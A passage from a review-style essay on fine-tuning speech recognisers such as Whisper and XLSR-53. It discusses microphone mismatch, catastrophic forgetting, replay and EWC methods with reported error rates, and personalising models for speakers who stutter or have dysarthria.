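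Their test compares different microphones within one model, so it mixes the difficulty of each signal with the effect of mismatch. Comparing models on the same microphone separates the two better. Error on the webcam was 4.40% after training on the condenser microphone and 2.32% after training on the webcam, so training on the matching microphone nearly halved it. Signal quality explains why the webcam had the highest error in both cases, but the training data still had a large effect on the size of the gap.

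The poorest microphone also provided the best training data. Of the eight single-microphone models, the one trained on the webcam had the lowest error on every microphone, including the condenser, and the one trained on the condenser had the highest. In the Thai experiment, too, training at three metres helped the close microphones much more than training on a close microphone helped at three metres. Poor recordings may force a model to rely on features of speech that survive noise and distortion, and these features are also present in clean recordings.

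Huang and colleagues don't report scores on domains that Whisper could already handle before fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't measure forgetting. They also fine-tuned only the decoder in these comparisons and kept the encoder, which processes the sound, frozen. The models therefore had less opportunity to specialise in one channel than fully fine-tuned models.

Their own method instead adds adapters to the encoder, trained so that audio from seven microphones produces the same features as the condenser recording of the same utterance. After they retrained the decoder on these features, error on webcam recordings, which were not used to train the adapters, fell from 2.48% to 1.70%. The method needs the same speech recorded on several microphones at once, which few operators arrange.

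### Less forgetting and better generalisation

If models forget because they fit features specific to a few speakers or one microphone, methods that limit forgetting should also help with new speakers and channels. Zaiem, Parcollet and Essid (2024) tested this in *Less Forgetting for Better Generalization*, using models with self-supervised pretraining. These models had first learned from speech without transcripts by predicting hidden parts of the audio from the parts around them.

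One of their models, XLSR-53, had 317 million parameters and had learned from 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages. They fine-tuned it on 50 hours of Danish sentences, all recorded in very similar conditions, and tested it on more recordings of that kind and on the Danish part of Common Voice, which volunteers recorded with many accents and devices. Each result is the mean of three runs.

| Fine-tuning method | WER on similar recordings (%) | WER on Common Voice (%) |
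|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 10.99 | 30.41 |
| Low-rank updates | 10.37 | 24.70 |
| EWC | 10.35 | 24.44 |
| Replay of pretraining on the Danish training audio | 11.22 | 29.48 |
| Replay of pretraining on English audiobooks | 9.29 | 23.56 |

The replay methods repeated the self-supervised task in about a quarter of the training steps after the first pass. Replay on English audiobooks reduced error on Danish Common Voice by 22.5% in relative terms, although the audiobooks contained no Danish. Replay on the narrow Danish recordings hardly helped. This fits the first two premises, because replaying English speech from many readers can help the model retain what speakers have in common, while the Danish recordings repeat the conditions the model is already overfitting to.

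Zaiem and colleagues also measured how much of the self-supervised task a second, smaller model had forgotten. They calculated its loss on that task after every pass of fine-tuning on English, for four fine-tuning methods. The three methods with the lowest error rates also had the lowest self-supervised loss. Among those three, however, replay had a slightly lower average error on the English tests (24.33%, compared with 24.76% for low-rank updates and 24.57% for EWC), even though its loss was about three times as high as theirs. This is a correlation across only four methods, and something else that the three share could explain it. For example, they all limit how closely the model fits a small data set.

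Averaging parameters seems to have a similar benefit. *Speech-FT* (2025) reports that merging a pretrained speech model with its fine-tuned version preserves its ability to support other speech tasks better than penalties on parameter changes or methods that train few parameters. Similar averaging reduces forgetting when a model is trained on a sequence of accents or languages.

### Objections

Forgetting also happens with varied data. Xue and colleagues' recogniser lost nearly all its ability on audiobooks after training on 300 hours of telephone calls from many speakers, and Whisper forgets old languages when it learns new ones from varied recordings. This is consistent with the premises, because averaging over speakers doesn't remove what all the new recordings have in common, such as a telephone line or a language. But the premises then explain only why narrow data might make forgetting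 worse. A proper test of that claim would keep the hours, training steps and learning rate fixed, vary only the number of speakers or microphones, and measure error on an old domain. None of these personalisation or microphone studies made that comparison.

Careful training can also limit the damage from narrow data. Sim and colleagues recommend a low learning rate and early stopping to reduce overfitting. Mehmood and colleagues ran simulations with learning rates of 0.00001 or less, changing mainly the last three encoder layers. Error on general speech rose by a relative average of only 1.6%, excluding 15 of the 288 runs, in which it rose by more than 6%. Narayanan and colleagues also used early stopping and a low learning rate, but fine-tuning on telephone speech still made their model worse on other domains. Mixing the telephone recordings with the original training data prevented this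 loss.

Simulating other channels is a cheaper option when the old data are gone. In the Thai experiment, adding reverberation to the condenser recordings reduced error at three metres from 97.95% to 80.30%, below the untuned model's error, and slightly improved accuracy on the condenser microphone itself. Using real recordings from the distant speakerphone gave a much lower error of 60.17%. Simulation also can't easily add new voices, and even cloned voices don't fully replace real ones.

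Some operators may not care about forgetting, because a personal recogniser has to understand only one person. Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2025), in *Fine-Tuning ASR for Stuttered Speech*, found that models personalised for people who stutter had significantly lower error rates than models trained across many speakers, especially on spontaneous speech. For these users, the purpose of the update is to learn what is peculiar to their voice.

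In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, Condado and Lobo (2026) describe adapting a model to one speaker. Condado, who has cerebral palsy and dysarthria, fine-tuned Whisper's large-v3 model on 765 recordings of his own speech, a little over three hours in total. To avoid overlap with the training sentences, Lobo wrote 100 test sentences without knowing them, and WER on this test set fell from 30.4% to 12.4%. Condado and Lobo write that generalisation to other speakers is "neither expected nor required", and they didn't test it.

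A model adapted to one speaker still needs to handle other recording conditions. Condado recorded all the training speech in a quiet office through a webcam microphone, and the recogniser does noticeably worse in noisy places, where he also needs it. Whether it must handle other voices depends on its use. Condado's phone app turns his speech into a synthetic voice, so it only has to transcribe him. A phone's general recogniser may also have to caption videos and transcribe calls, and adapting it to the owner could make it worse at transcribing other people. Condado trained only low-rank matrices, which software could switch off for other speakers.
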